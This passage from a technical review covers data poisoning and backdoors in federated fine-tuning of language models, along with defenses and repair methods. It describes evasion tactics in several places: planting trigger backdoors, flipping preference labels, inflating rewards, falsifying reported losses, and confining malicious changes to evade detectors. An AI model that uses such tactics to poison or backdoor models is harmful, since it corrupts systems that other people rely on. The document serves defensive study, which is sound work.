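which drops below 0.8 once the noise is more than half as long as $m$. The malicious clients then look as isolated as scattered honest ones, and averaging cancels much of the noise but none of $m$. The trick would backfire in a round where the honest clients agree, since the isolated clients would then be the outliers. Nobody appears to have tried it against FedGraph.

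### Comparing each client with groups

A graph link joins two clients. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use links that join several clients at once, called hyperedges. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants that may send anything.) Their threat model lets malicious clients upload any adapter that stays close to the current shared model. If $\hat B_\ell\hat A_\ell$ is a malicious client's product in layer $\ell$, and $B_\ell A_\ell$ the shared one, the attacker must satisfy

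$$\sum_\ell \Big\lVert \tfrac{\alpha_\ell}{q_\ell}\big(\hat B_\ell\hat A_\ell - B_\ell A_\ell\big)\Big\rVert_F^2 \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where $\alpha_\ell/q_\ell$ is the usual LoRA scaling and $\varepsilon$ sets the allowed distance. Attackers accept this limit to avoid detection; the server doesn't impose it. It rules out the crude attack of enlarging an update but leaves the direction free. The refusal-poisoning clients in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, whose updates were closer to the shared model than honest ones, would fit easily.

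The defense, HMP-GAE, works in four steps:

1. The server computes the change in each client's product, and a small neural network compresses it into a short vector.
2. Each client and its nearest neighbors form a hyperedge, so one client can belong to several.
3. In message passing, each hyperedge collects the average of its members' vectors, and each client then collects the average of its hyperedges' vectors.
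4. A decoder tries to work out from the resulting vectors which clients belong together. The server lowers the weight of a client that the decoder places badly or whose vector has shifted since the previous round.

If a client's combined error is $\zeta$, the server multiplies its ordinary weight by $e^{-\zeta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strict the rule is, and rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, with $\tau = 1$ and seven clients holding equal data, if the five honest clients each have an error of 1 and the two malicious clients each have an error of 4, each malicious client's share of the total weight falls from 14% to about 1%.

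The server measures products but still averages the factors, so the resulting cross terms enter the shared model without inspection.

In the tests, five honest clients and two malicious ones fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) to sort news articles and online questions by topic. HMP-GAE reduced the weights of the two malicious clients to nearly zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed both malicious clients, but it excluded one honest client for most of the 50 rounds.

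Accuracy differed less than the weights did. HMP-GAE beat the best of three older rules by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, for example 91.44% against 90.23% for Llama-3.2 on news. Li and colleagues report no run without malicious clients and none with plain averaging, so it's unclear how much harm the attack did. They define the attacker's goal as a high attack success rate, but they report only accuracy, model uncertainty and perplexity. The trial is evidence that the method can identify two particular attackers in a small simulation, but it provides no evidence about refusals or backdoors.

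### Recovering what honest clients share

He, Chen and Feng (2026) take a statistical approach in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* and prove when their method, CLAIR, will find "contaminated" clients. They define a contaminated client as one whose adapter lacks the structure that the others share, whether or not the client is malicious.

CLAIR assumes that honest clients' adapters respond to the same input patterns, given by a common $A$, while each client has its own $B$. For two honest clients $j$ and $k$ with weights $W^{(j)}$ and $W^{(k)}$,

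$$W^{(j)} - W^{(k)} = \big(B^{(j)} - B^{(k)}\big)A.$$

The base model cancels out of the difference between two clients, so the server doesn't need to know it. If both clients are honest, the difference responds only to the patterns in $A$. For example, if $A$ picks up just the first input feature, two honest clients differ only in how they respond to that feature. If a contaminated client also responds to the third feature, its difference from every honest client will too.

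The server stacks the differences for all pairs into one tall matrix $D$ and splits it into two parts. One part, $L$, has low rank and captures the shared patterns. The other, $S$, is block-sparse, meaning that whole client pairs in it are zero, and it captures the contamination. CLAIR finds them by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\sum_g \omega_g\lVert D_g - L_g - S_g\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_L\lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda_S\sum_g\lVert S_g\rVert_F,$$

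where $g$ runs over the client pairs and the $\omega_g$ are weights. The term with $\lambda_L$ adds up the singular values of $L$ and keeps its rank low, while the term with $\lambda_S$ pushes whole blocks of $S$ to zero. The server then removes the shared patterns from every difference and checks what remains.

If three of ten clients are contaminated, an honest client matches the six other honest clients, or 67% of the other nine. A contaminated client matches at most the other two contaminated ones, or 22%. A rule that keeps clients matching at least half of the others therefore separates the two groups.

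CLAIR gives each remaining client its own refined model instead of one shared model. The refinement keeps the client's response to the shared patterns and averages out errors outside those patterns. By one of the paper's theorems, seven honest clients using a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs would cut their expected squared error by about 86%. This assumes the server knows the shared patterns exactly and the clients' errors are alike and evenly spread.

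The guarantee of finding the contaminated clients needs all of the following:

- The honest clients' $A$ factors span the same patterns, or nearly the same ones.
- Their $B$ factors differ enough to reveal every shared pattern.
- No pair of clients accounts for too much of the shared signal. A constant $\mu \ge 1$ measures this, and 1 is the best case.
- Contaminated clients affect only a small share of the pairs.
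- Every contaminated client differs from every honest one outside the shared patterns.
- Honest clients are in the majority.

CLAIR then recovers the honest group exactly if the measurements are exact. If they are noisy, the probability of exact recovery approaches 1 as the number of clients grows, provided that the clients' training errors are independent, small enough and zero on average.

The limit on affected pairs is much stricter than the requirement of an honest majority. If a share $u$ of the pairs includes a contaminated client and the adapters have rank $r$, the theorem requires $\sqrt{\mu r u}$ to be below a bound that is always less than 1/4. One contaminated client among $K$ affects a share $2/K$ of the pairs, so the guarantee requires more than $32\mu r$ clients. Even in the best case, $\mu = 1$, that means more than 64 clients at rank 2 and more than 256 at rank 8. The method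 may work outside these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

He and colleagues also simulated linear regression at rank 2 with 5, 10 or 20 clients, 40% of them contaminated with random numbers. These settings are far outside the range the theorem covers, so the results don't test it. In a separate experiment, clients fine-tuned a Transformer to copy text. They reported accurate detection and better results for honest clients than from training alone or plain averaging. Neither setup included an attacker who chooses the update.

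A deliberate attacker would probably exploit the condition that malicious clients differ from honest ones outside the shared patterns, which He and colleagues call mild. CLAIR cannot detect a malicious client that keeps the shared $A$ and confines its harmful changes to $B$. Under FFA-LoRA, where every client has the same fixed $A$, the remainder is zero for all clients. Even in ordinary federated fine-tuning, clients start each round from the same $A$ and take only a few steps, so the malicious clients' patterns may stay close to the honest ones.

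### Judging clients by the more stable factor

The defense in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) checks only the $A$ factor for signs of malicious clients, because the $B$ factor varied a lot even among honest clients. The tests used convolutional and recurrent networks for image classification and did not include language models.

A defense called Horus uses LoRA only in the first and last layers. For each client's LoRA matrix $A$, the server calculates how much of the total strength lies in the five strongest directions and how evenly it spreads over all directions. A client's score rises as either measure moves away from the round's average. The server drops clients that score above the 95th percentile and gives the others more weight if their main direction matches that of the previous shared model.

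Ten clients took part in each round, two of them malicious. With ten scores, only the highest normally exceeds the 95th percentile, so the server would drop one client per round. This leaves at least one malicious client in, and it would exclude an honest client in a round with no malicious clients. The defense then relies on the weighting by direction to limit the influence of any malicious client that remains.

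Horus still had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and degree of heterogeneity. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 48.4% when the server scored $A$, 37.6% when it scored $B$, and 39.8% when it scored both. The attacks were meant to lower accuracy, so the results don't show how well Horus prevents hidden behavior.

The advantage of $A$ may not carry over to language models. Tao and colleagues' probe separated malicious from honest clients using $B$. $A$ starts each federation with random values, which a few training steps hardly change. A malicious client could also leave $A$ unchanged and train only $B$, and its score would then look ordinary.

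### One malicious client, similar honest clients, a malicious majority

These cases test what each method assumes about the other clients. Only the teams that proposed the four methods appear to have published results on them. Li and colleagues have released their code, which should make their results easier to reproduce.

Defenses that look for agreement among malicious clients can miss one acting alone. When Chen and colleagues made one client in ten malicious, FedGraph caught it in only 32% of cases on average and wrongly excluded about 12% of honest uploads. They point out that the attack was weak, with an average success of 10% under plain averaging. But one of the five backdoors reached 37%, and a lone client in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* made the model refuse most questions on its target topic. Having more malicious clients doesn't always make detection easier. With three of them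 and the "Current year: 2024" trigger, FedGraph caught 17% of malicious uploads, and attack success was 34%, slightly higher than the 31% under plain averaging.

CLAIR should handle a lone malicious client better, because a client that matches no other client fails the vote. HMP-GAE scores each client's own error, so it could in principle flag a lone attacker too, but the tests always included two malicious clients. Horus can drop a lone attacker only if that client has the highest score.

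FedGraph caught 92% of malicious uploads when all clients' data came from the same distribution and 85% when the data differed most. Honest clients with near-identical data could be mistaken for malicious ones because their uploads are also similar to one another, but in this test the six honest clients outnumbered the four malicious ones. The clients' data differed only in the mix of short and long texts, so the test is weak evidence of how FedGraph would perform in a federation of hospitals and banks.

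FedGraph would have more trouble if honest and malicious updates were also similar to each other. The two updates in the earlier illustration, which both push toward direct answers, had a similarity of 0.92. If all ten clients were that similar, each would have a degree of 9 and the server would keep them all.

CLAIR has no guarantee when honest clients are nearly identical, because the differences between their $B$ factors are then too small to reveal the shared patterns. The server's findings would depend on how it sets $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_S$. Near-identical data should make HMP-GAE's task easier, since honest clients would resemble their neighbors, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. Horus would still drop one client per round, however similar the clients were.

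FedGraph's design makes it vulnerable to a malicious majority. If six of ten clients are malicious and have similar fingerprints, they form the only group large enough to keep, and FedGraph treats the honest clients as outliers and gives them zero weight. CLAIR would likewise accept a coordinated majority as its honest group. He et al. note that the requirement for an honest majority could be relaxed if the contaminated clients differed enough from one another, but an attacker who controls them all can make them alike. HMP-GAE and Horus judge each client against the median or average of the round, which a majority can shift.

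In all the tests on language models, the same clients uploaded updates in every round. If the server sampled only a few clients per round, as in Ye and colleagues' setup, malicious clients would sometimes outnumber honest ones. A method that treats the larger group as honest could then discard the only honest update.

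## Trials of repairing the model after aggregation

A server can also accept the poisoned average and retrain the model before release. This repair doesn't require access to individual uploads, so it works in federations that hide them. It never excludes an honest client by mistake, and it doesn't require honest clients to outnumber malicious ones in each round. However, the server needs its own safety data and enough computing power to fine-tune the model, and the clients have to trust it to decide how the model should behave. The server also never learns which clients sent poisoned updates, so the malicious clients stay in the federation.

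### Fine-tuning on safety examples

Ye and colleagues let their attack run for all 100 rounds, then had the server fine-tune the final averaged adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a safe answer, and the others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer to keep the model useful. This is a substantial amount of training, though Ye and colleagues describe it as a few steps. The shared model goes through only about 1,000 steps in sequence across 100 rounds of 10 local steps. If the server used the clients' batch size of 16, it went over its examples eight times.

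They compared three sources for the examples:

- The server samples them from an existing dataset.
- An outside model writes them. Ye and colleagues used Mistral.
- The attacked model writes them itself.

In the second and third cases, the server prompts the model to write questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information. It then gives each question back to the model with a note that the question is dangerous and should not be answered directly, and asks for a safe response. For the ordinary examples, it prompts the model to write practical everyday questions and then answer them without any note.

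The table gives the MD-Judge safety rate (%) followed by the helpfulness score, MT-1, for Llama2-7B with three malicious clients in ten.

| Honest data, malicious data | No attack | Attacked | Repaired with existing dataset | Repaired with outside model's data | Repaired with attacked model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.15 / 4.19 | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
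| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.27 / 4.75 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 66.15 / 4.19 | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 43.27 / 4.75 | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

The abstract claims a gain of up to 69 points, which matches the second row, but the gain in the third row is slightly larger, at 71.7 points. Data from the outside model made the attacked model safer than the unattacked one in every row, by 17 to 39 points. The attacked model's own data did too, by smaller margins. The existing dataset recovered less than half of the lost safety in every row, and only about a sixth in the second.

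Part of the advantage of generated data may come from the choice of test. AdvBench consists of direct requests for harmful help, and the server prompts for much the same thing, so the generated examples probably resemble AdvBench more than samples from a general dataset do. Ye and colleagues scored safety in three ways, all on AdvBench. Testing on harmful requests with different topics and phrasing would show how far the repair generalizes.

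The repair also works on a model that nobody attacked. With ten honest clients holding WildChat data, the outside model's examples raised the MD-Judge score from 43.27 to 74.62, and the model's own examples raised it to 69.62. The server is therefore teaching safe behavior that the honest clients never fully taught, as well as undoing the attack. This is convenient, because the server can run the repair without first establishing that an attack took place. (The repaired clean model scored lower than the repaired attacked model in the second row, 74.62 against 82.12, so gaps of that size between single runs probably mean little.)

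The federation's setup had little effect on the final result. When Ye and colleagues repaired the model with the outside model's data, keyword scores were between 74 and 82 at malicious shares from 10% to 40%, with no downward trend. MD-Judge scores after repair were 80.77 with 50 clients and 82.12 with 100. On Mistral-7B, the keyword score recovered from 45.77 to 89.04, close to the clean model's 89.81. The six robust aggregation rules they tested gave weak protection against this attack, but after the repair the MD-Judge score was between 82.31 and 88.08 with each of them and with plain averaging.

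The attacked model can still write safe answers when the server tells it that a question is dangerous, so the attack seems to have changed the model's default behavior without removing its ability to behave safely. But Ye and colleagues didn't test one risk of repairing the model with data it generated itself. If malicious clients have trained the model to refuse questions about one political party, for example, it may also refuse some of the server's ordinary questions, and those refusals would become training examples.

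### What the repair does to helpfulness

Ye and colleagues conclude that the repair does not significantly reduce helpfulness. With the outside model's data, this holds for the LMSYS-Chat runs, where MT-1 barely changed. In the WildChat runs, MT-1 fell 0.2 to 0.3 below the attacked model's score and 0.4 to 0.6 below the clean model's. Repairing with the attacked model's own data lowered MT-1 by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the LMSYS-Chat runs. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so some of these differences could be chance. When Ye and colleagues varied the self-generated repair from 100 to 500 steps, MT-1 was highest at 400 steps in all four data pairings. The lowest safety score they report for the WildChat and BeaverTails pairing was 41.73, which is 29 points above the attacked model's.

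They also tested one specialized skill, programming, in the federation where honest clients held half chat data and half code. The attacked model solved 24 of 164 problems, the repaired model 29 and the clean model 28. They did not test whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, a likely side effect of training on hundreds of refusals.

Li, Ngai and colleagues found a larger drawback in *PEFT-as-an-Attack*. They ran the repair as extra rounds of federated training, in the experiment where malicious clients took part only in the first few rounds. In the last four of 14 rounds, the only participants were three "alignment clients", which trained on CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a set of AI-generated conversations designed to teach a model harmlessness. Attack success fell from peaks of 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench to below 10% on both, roughly where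 it had been before the attack.

Li, Ngai and colleagues write in their abstract that the repair "significantly sacrifices the model accuracy on the target task", but their detailed results are milder. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions, the task the federation was training for, and 20% on mathematics, which was not part of the training. Mathematics accuracy normally falls when a model trains only on medicine, but the team found that the decline was much larger once the alignment clients took over. A consortium that wants only a medical question-answering system might accept these losses, but one that wants a general assistant with extra medical knowledge probably would not.

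Several differences between the two studies could explain why the model lost little of its other skills in one and much more in the other. The most obvious is the repair data. Ye's server mixed ordinary questions and helpful answers into its examples, while the alignment clients had only conversations about harm, so nothing in their training helped preserve the model's other skills.

The alignment clients may also have trained more aggressively. If both groups kept their federations' learning rates for the repair, each alignment client's steps were about 20 times as large as those of Ye's server. The server took 500 steps and each alignment client took at most 200, but a few hundred large steps on narrow data can easily overwrite skills that small steps would preserve.

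The models also differed in how much ability they had to lose. Li, Ngai and colleagues used chat models that their developers had already trained for many tasks, and tested them on exam questions with one correct answer. Ye's pretrained model had an MT-1 score of only about 4 out of 10, and a language model rated its answers. An exam would probably reveal damage that a general rating misses. To separate these explanations, researchers could repair one attacked chat model with and without ordinary examples, at both learning rates, and give every version the same exams.

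### Methods from centralized fine-tuning

Most research on repairing fine-tuned models concerns companies that fine-tune a model on data a customer uploads. A customer who uploads harmful examples damages one model, and there are no client updates to average. The three studies below use this centralized setting and include no malicious federated clients, so it is unknown how well their methods would work in a federation.

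The oldest is Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, who removed weights instead of retraining them. They started from a weakness in earlier defenses, which harden a model before fine-tuning or restrain it during fine-tuning. Those defenses failed when the customer's training used a high learning rate or many passes over the data. A federated server is in a similar position, since it can't verify how a client trained. Antidote acts after training and ignores how the damage came about. It runs the damaged model on 2,000 harmful examples and scores each weight $w_j$ by its importance,

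$$h_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{X\in\mathcal D} |w_j|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. A large weight on a strong input scores high, and a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero scores low. The server then sets the top 20% of weights to zero (5% for a mathematics task).

In a test on Llama2-7B, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest taught the model to classify film reviews. Antidote lowered the share of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.18% to 93.35%. Fine-tuning on clean reviews alone left 52.3% of answers harmful, so Antidote undid roughly half the damage the harmful examples had added. The method needs little computation, but later methods have achieved much stronger results in their own tests.

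The choice of repair method also matters. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make chat models unsafe, then used the same six to restore the safety of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, restored safety best overall. It notably reduced Llama's general ability, but not Gemma's.

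DPO is the general recommendation, but it was not the strongest repair for models made unsafe with LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA for compressed models. Malicious clients in the federated attacks on refusal fine-tune a LoRA adapter on harmful answers, so the recommendation doesn't clearly apply to these attacks. Thirteen harmful examples were enough for LoRA to severely weaken the safety of some models. Most of the methods had failed to make Gemma unsafe, and repairing those still-safe models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO (a method that combines imitation of good answers with a preference term) made them less safe. This suggests checking whether a model is unsafe before repairing it, at least when the base model already refuses well, although Ye's result on a clean federation suggests that a server can safely repair every model as a precaution.

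The choice of repair data had a large effect here too. One public preference dataset, safe-rlhf, restored safety better than another, hh-rlhf, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to safe-rlhf's size and broader coverage of harmful topics. The kinds of harm that remained after a repair depended more on the dataset than on the training method or the model. Similarly, Ye found that a repair could recover a sixth of the lost safety or more than all of it, depending on the source of the examples.

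In July 2026, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, proposed preparing the repair before the damage happens. The company trains a small LoRA adapter, the patch, against a model that it damages on purpose. Training alternates between two steps. It first updates the model's weights $\theta$ on a batch of harmful examples $B_h$ and a batch of ordinary task examples $B_t$, as a malicious customer's data might:

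$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_1\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(B_h) + L(B_t)\big],$$

where $L$ is the model's error on a batch and $\eta_1$ is the step size. The second step freezes those weights and updates only the patch $\phi$, on refusals $B_{\text{ref}}$ and ordinary examples:

$$\phi' = \phi - \eta_2\,\nabla_\phi\big[L(B_{\text{ref}}) + L(B_t)\big],$$

with $L$ now measured on the damaged model plus the patch, $\theta' + \phi$.

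The damage grows from step to step, so the patch has to restore refusals at every level of damage. Adding the patch to a customer's finished model takes the company about half a second and needs no adjustment for that customer.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the undefended models answered 2% to 18% of harmful requests safely, and the patch raised this to 100% in all six cases. It beat the best competing method by up to 77 points. In the six cases that mixed harmful data with task data, the patched models answered 94% to 100% of harmful requests safely, and their task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the undefended models'.

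A poisoned federation resembles the mixed cases more closely, because honest clients contribute ordinary data, and TRACE's advantage was much smaller in those cases. SafeDelta, an older method that filters the customer's weight changes, scored 98% on Llama and 100% on Qwen in all the mixed cases, slightly better than TRACE on Qwen. Li, He and colleagues argue that such methods lose more task performance as the repair gets stronger.

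A federated server could apply a TRACE patch to the merged model, but it would have to add the product of the patch's factors to the product of the adapter's factors. Adding the factors themselves would create the same kind of cross terms as FedIT. TRACE assumes that customers can only query the finished model and never receive its weights or the patch, but federated clients receive the weights. A client that has the model from before and after the repair can subtract one from the other to recover the patch, then train its next update to resist it.

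### Backdoors that a repair may leave in place

All these repairs teach a model to respond safely to harmful requests, and the tests measure how well it does so. A backdoor that depends on a trigger may survive such a repair, as it survives honest clients' training, because the trigger doesn't appear in the data. The server couldn't detect the backdoor with AdvBench either, since the repaired model could score 84% on the ordinary list and still comply with nearly every harmful request that includes a secret trigger phrase.

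This argument is based on how training works. None of the repair studies above planted a trigger and then measured attack success with and without it. The nearest evidence is a study by Luong and Chen, which *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) cites as finding that standard fine-tuning on clean data fails to remove backdoors from LoRA adapters. Refusals on a single topic, planted without a trigger, might be easier to repair, since the server's ordinary questions could include that topic. But the server's safety examples also teach the model to refuse, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

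Fu and Gao studied defenses that target the backdoor itself. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, the defender runs a few prompts with and without an added phrase and finds the direction $u_1$ in which the adapter's output changes most. It then removes that direction from $B$:

$$B' = (I - u_1u_1^\top)\,B.$$

For instance, if $u_1$ were the first output coordinate, the first row of $B$ would become zero. The defender does not need to know the trigger, since harmless endings such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction. This happens because the strongest direction in $B$ dominates the adapter's response to almost any added phrase. On Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the method lowered attack success from 70.3% to zero on 1,000 test prompts, in under five seconds.

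They then tested whether the backdoor was really gone by merging the cleaned adapter into the base model, attaching a new adapter, and training it on five poisoned examples. The table gives attack success (%) on 12 test prompts after each pass over those examples.

| Starting point | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter with one direction removed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
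| Base model that never had the backdoor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0 | 41.7 | 100 |
| Backdoored adapter with six directions removed from both factors | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with directions added from a harmless adapter | 0 | 25.0 | 100 |

The cleaned adapter relearned the backdoor in one pass, while the base model needed two. Its average error on the poisoned examples during the first pass was 0.399, against 2.270 for the base model, which means much of the backdoor was still in the weights. The backdoor returned similarly fast after several other weight-editing methods, with attack success of at least 91.7% after one pass. With six directions removed, the adapter no longer relearned the backdoor faster than the base model, and replacing those directions with ones from a harmless adapter slowed relearning further. On a larger test with 50 prompts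 and three random seeds, replacing the directions still allowed 43.3% attack success after two passes.

The further training in this experiment used new poison, so it does not show that a suppressed backdoor comes back by itself when honest clients continue training on clean data. The head start in relearning the backdoor was also short, since even a model that never had it learned it by the second pass. Most of the detailed tests used the 0.5-billion-parameter model and an adapter that one party had trained, with no averaging. On Spark-X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model, removing one direction lowered attack success only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

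The method removes the adapter's strongest direction whether or not it is related to a backdoor, which may be the more serious limit for a federation. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. In an averaged adapter with one malicious client in ten, the strongest direction could well come from the honest clients. Removing it would then erase what the adapter learned from them and leave the backdoor mostly intact.

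### Repairing between rounds

The timing of a repair matters because malicious clients can keep training. In Ye's experiment, the server repaired the model once, after the last round, so no malicious update could follow. If clients use the shared model while training continues, as phones might, repairing it every round may be useful. A malicious client selected in the next round would then train the repaired model on harmful data again.

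A simple calculation shows what to expect from a repair in every round. Let $h$ be the harm in the model just after a repair, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose each round's malicious updates close a fraction $a$ of the gap between $h$ and 1, and the repair then removes a fraction $r$ of the harm. The harm after the next repair is

$$h' = (1-r)\,\big[h + a\,(1-h)\big],$$

and over many rounds it settles at

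$$h^* = \frac{(1-r)\,a}{1-(1-r)(1-a)}.$$

With attack strength $a = 0.1$ and repair strength $r = 0.5$, the harm settles at about 0.09. If the repair is only as strong as the attack ($r = 0.1$), it settles at 0.47. Repair therefore limits the harm but never eliminates it, and a light repair each round could leave a model that complies with many harmful requests. When the server stops repairing, the harm starts to grow again.

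The results in *PEFT-as-an-Attack* suggest that attack and repair can take a similar number of rounds. Three malicious clients among twelve needed at most five rounds to raise attack success to its peak, and three alignment clients needed four to bring it down again. But the two groups never trained in the same round. If they had, the alignment clients' updates would have been averaged with newly poisoned ones.

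The closest test of repeated attack and repair is again centralized. Zhang, Li and colleagues used ORPO to make Llama-3.1-8B unsafe and then safe again five times in a row. Over the cycles, the repaired model gradually became less safe, the attacked model gradually became less unsafe, and general ability declined modestly. The calculation above does not capture these changes in safety because it keeps $a$ and $r$ constant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scores would level off after more cycles. Each attack and each repair in their experiment was a full round of fine-tuning. In a federation, where the steps are smaller and honest clients also train, the model might degrade faster or slower.

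Repairing every round also shows malicious clients which harmful behavior survived, so they can concentrate on that.

A server could avoid this by continuing federated training on an unrepaired copy of the model and repairing a separate copy for each release, so that no client trains on top of a repair. Poison would accumulate in the training copy, but Ye's single repair worked after poison had accumulated for 100 rounds. The arrangement fails if clients train from the released copy instead of the one the server sends them. Clients could also compare the two copies to work out what the repair changed.

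## Evidence on poisoned preference alignment

In the attacks described so far, a malicious client trains on text that it wants the model to produce. Preference alignment instead trains a model on comparisons. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favor similar answers. An attacker can do damage without writing anything, by marking the worse answer as better. Researchers have proposed several ways to run preference alignment in a federation but have hardly studied attacks on them. A short literature search in October 2026 found no published attack on the main federated preference methods, so the nearest evidence comes from centralized training, where one party holds all the comparisons.

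### From comparisons to a trained model

Most preference alignment starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden reward $r$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\Pr[y \succ z \mid x] = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big).$$

If the rewards are 2 and 1, about 73% of people should prefer the first answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the recorded choices, then trains the language model to give high-reward answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage.

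DPO skips the reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, the loss on one comparison is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Before training, the model equals the reference, so $h = 0$ and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$. Swapping the two answers turns $h$ into $-h$. A model with $h = 2$ has a loss of 0.13 on the honest comparison and 2.13 on the flipped one, so the flipped comparison pulls much harder on it.

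### What a malicious client could alter

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes **FedBis**, a method in which clients never train the language model. Each client asks a model its everyday questions, gets two answers to each and picks one. It then trains a binary selector, which reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the better one. The server averages the clients' selectors over many rounds. It then generates several answers to each of its own instructions, uses the selector to pick the better answer in every pair, and runs DPO on the results.

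A malicious client can flip its choices or alter its selector before uploading it. It can't put its own text into the language model's training data, because the server's model writes the answers. Planting a secret trigger should therefore be hard, since the trigger would probably never appear in the server's instructions. A broad bias is easier to plant. If the averaged selector favors longer answers, for example, that bias affects every comparison it labels for the server.

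FedBiscuit, the same researchers' second method, trains an odd number of selectors and decides each comparison by majority vote. Periodically, clients report their training loss on every selector, and the server uses these losses to sort clients into equal-sized clusters, each of which trains one selector. Wu and colleagues wanted to accommodate clients with different preferences and to keep the language model from exploiting the quirks of a single selector.

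Voting among the selectors might also limit an attacker. Suppose 30 clients train three selectors in clusters of ten. Six malicious clients would be a majority in one cluster, but their selector would decide a comparison only when the other two disagreed. However, the server assigns clusters using losses that the clients report, so malicious clients could lie to get into the clusters they want. Twelve of them, 40% of the federation, could form the majority in two of the three clusters.

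**FedRLHF.** Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, moved the reinforcement learning onto the clients. Client $k$ adds its user's feedback $H_k$ to an ordinary reward $R_k^0$,

$$R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k,$$

trains its copy of the model on the total for a few steps, and uploads the change. The server takes a plain average. A malicious client controls the feedback, the scale $\lambda$ and the upload. The method's convergence proof assumes that feedback never exceeds a fixed limit, but the server sees neither feedback nor rewards, so it can't enforce one. If honest rewards stay between 0 and 1 and a malicious client assigns 50 to an answer it wants, the gradient from that answer is 50 times as large as the gradient from a reward of 1. Fan and colleagues note that the server could use a median instead of an average, though the median did little against the removal of refusals in the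 tests of older rules.

In federated DPO, clients run DPO on their own comparisons and upload adapters, which the server averages as in FedAvg. A malicious client has the most freedom in this setup because it can write the prompts and both answers as well as choose the labels. If it labels a harmful answer as preferred over a refusal, it trains the model toward complying and directly against refusing. It can also use a different reference model from the other clients.

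Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, call differences between clients' references "reference drift". They propose that the server broadcast the current shared model as the new reference every few rounds. This could weaken security, because if the shared model is already poisoned when the server broadcasts it, the poisoned behavior becomes the baseline that honest clients' training stays close to.

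*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a method that keeps each client's adapter private and averages updates to the base model instead. A malicious client's adapter can't reach other clients, but its base-model update can. For a 768 × 768 matrix, that update contains 589,824 numbers, compared with 12,288 for a rank-8 adapter.

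These methods are at an early stage even without attackers. Jiang and Sarkar tested theirs with five clients holding 120 comparisons each and a model of about 82 million parameters. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar used 120 comparisons in total and a 16-million-parameter model built from scratch. Without synchronized references, their federated DPO stalled at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, roughly the loss of a model that has learned nothing. They propose that future benchmarks include a federation with malicious clients, for example 10% of the total.

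In the closest federated attack, from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, malicious clients train on written refusals rather than preference comparisons. According to that paper, federated alignment research typically assumes that clients do their safety training during instruction tuning, which may be why attacks have concentrated on that stage.

### Centralized attacks on preference data

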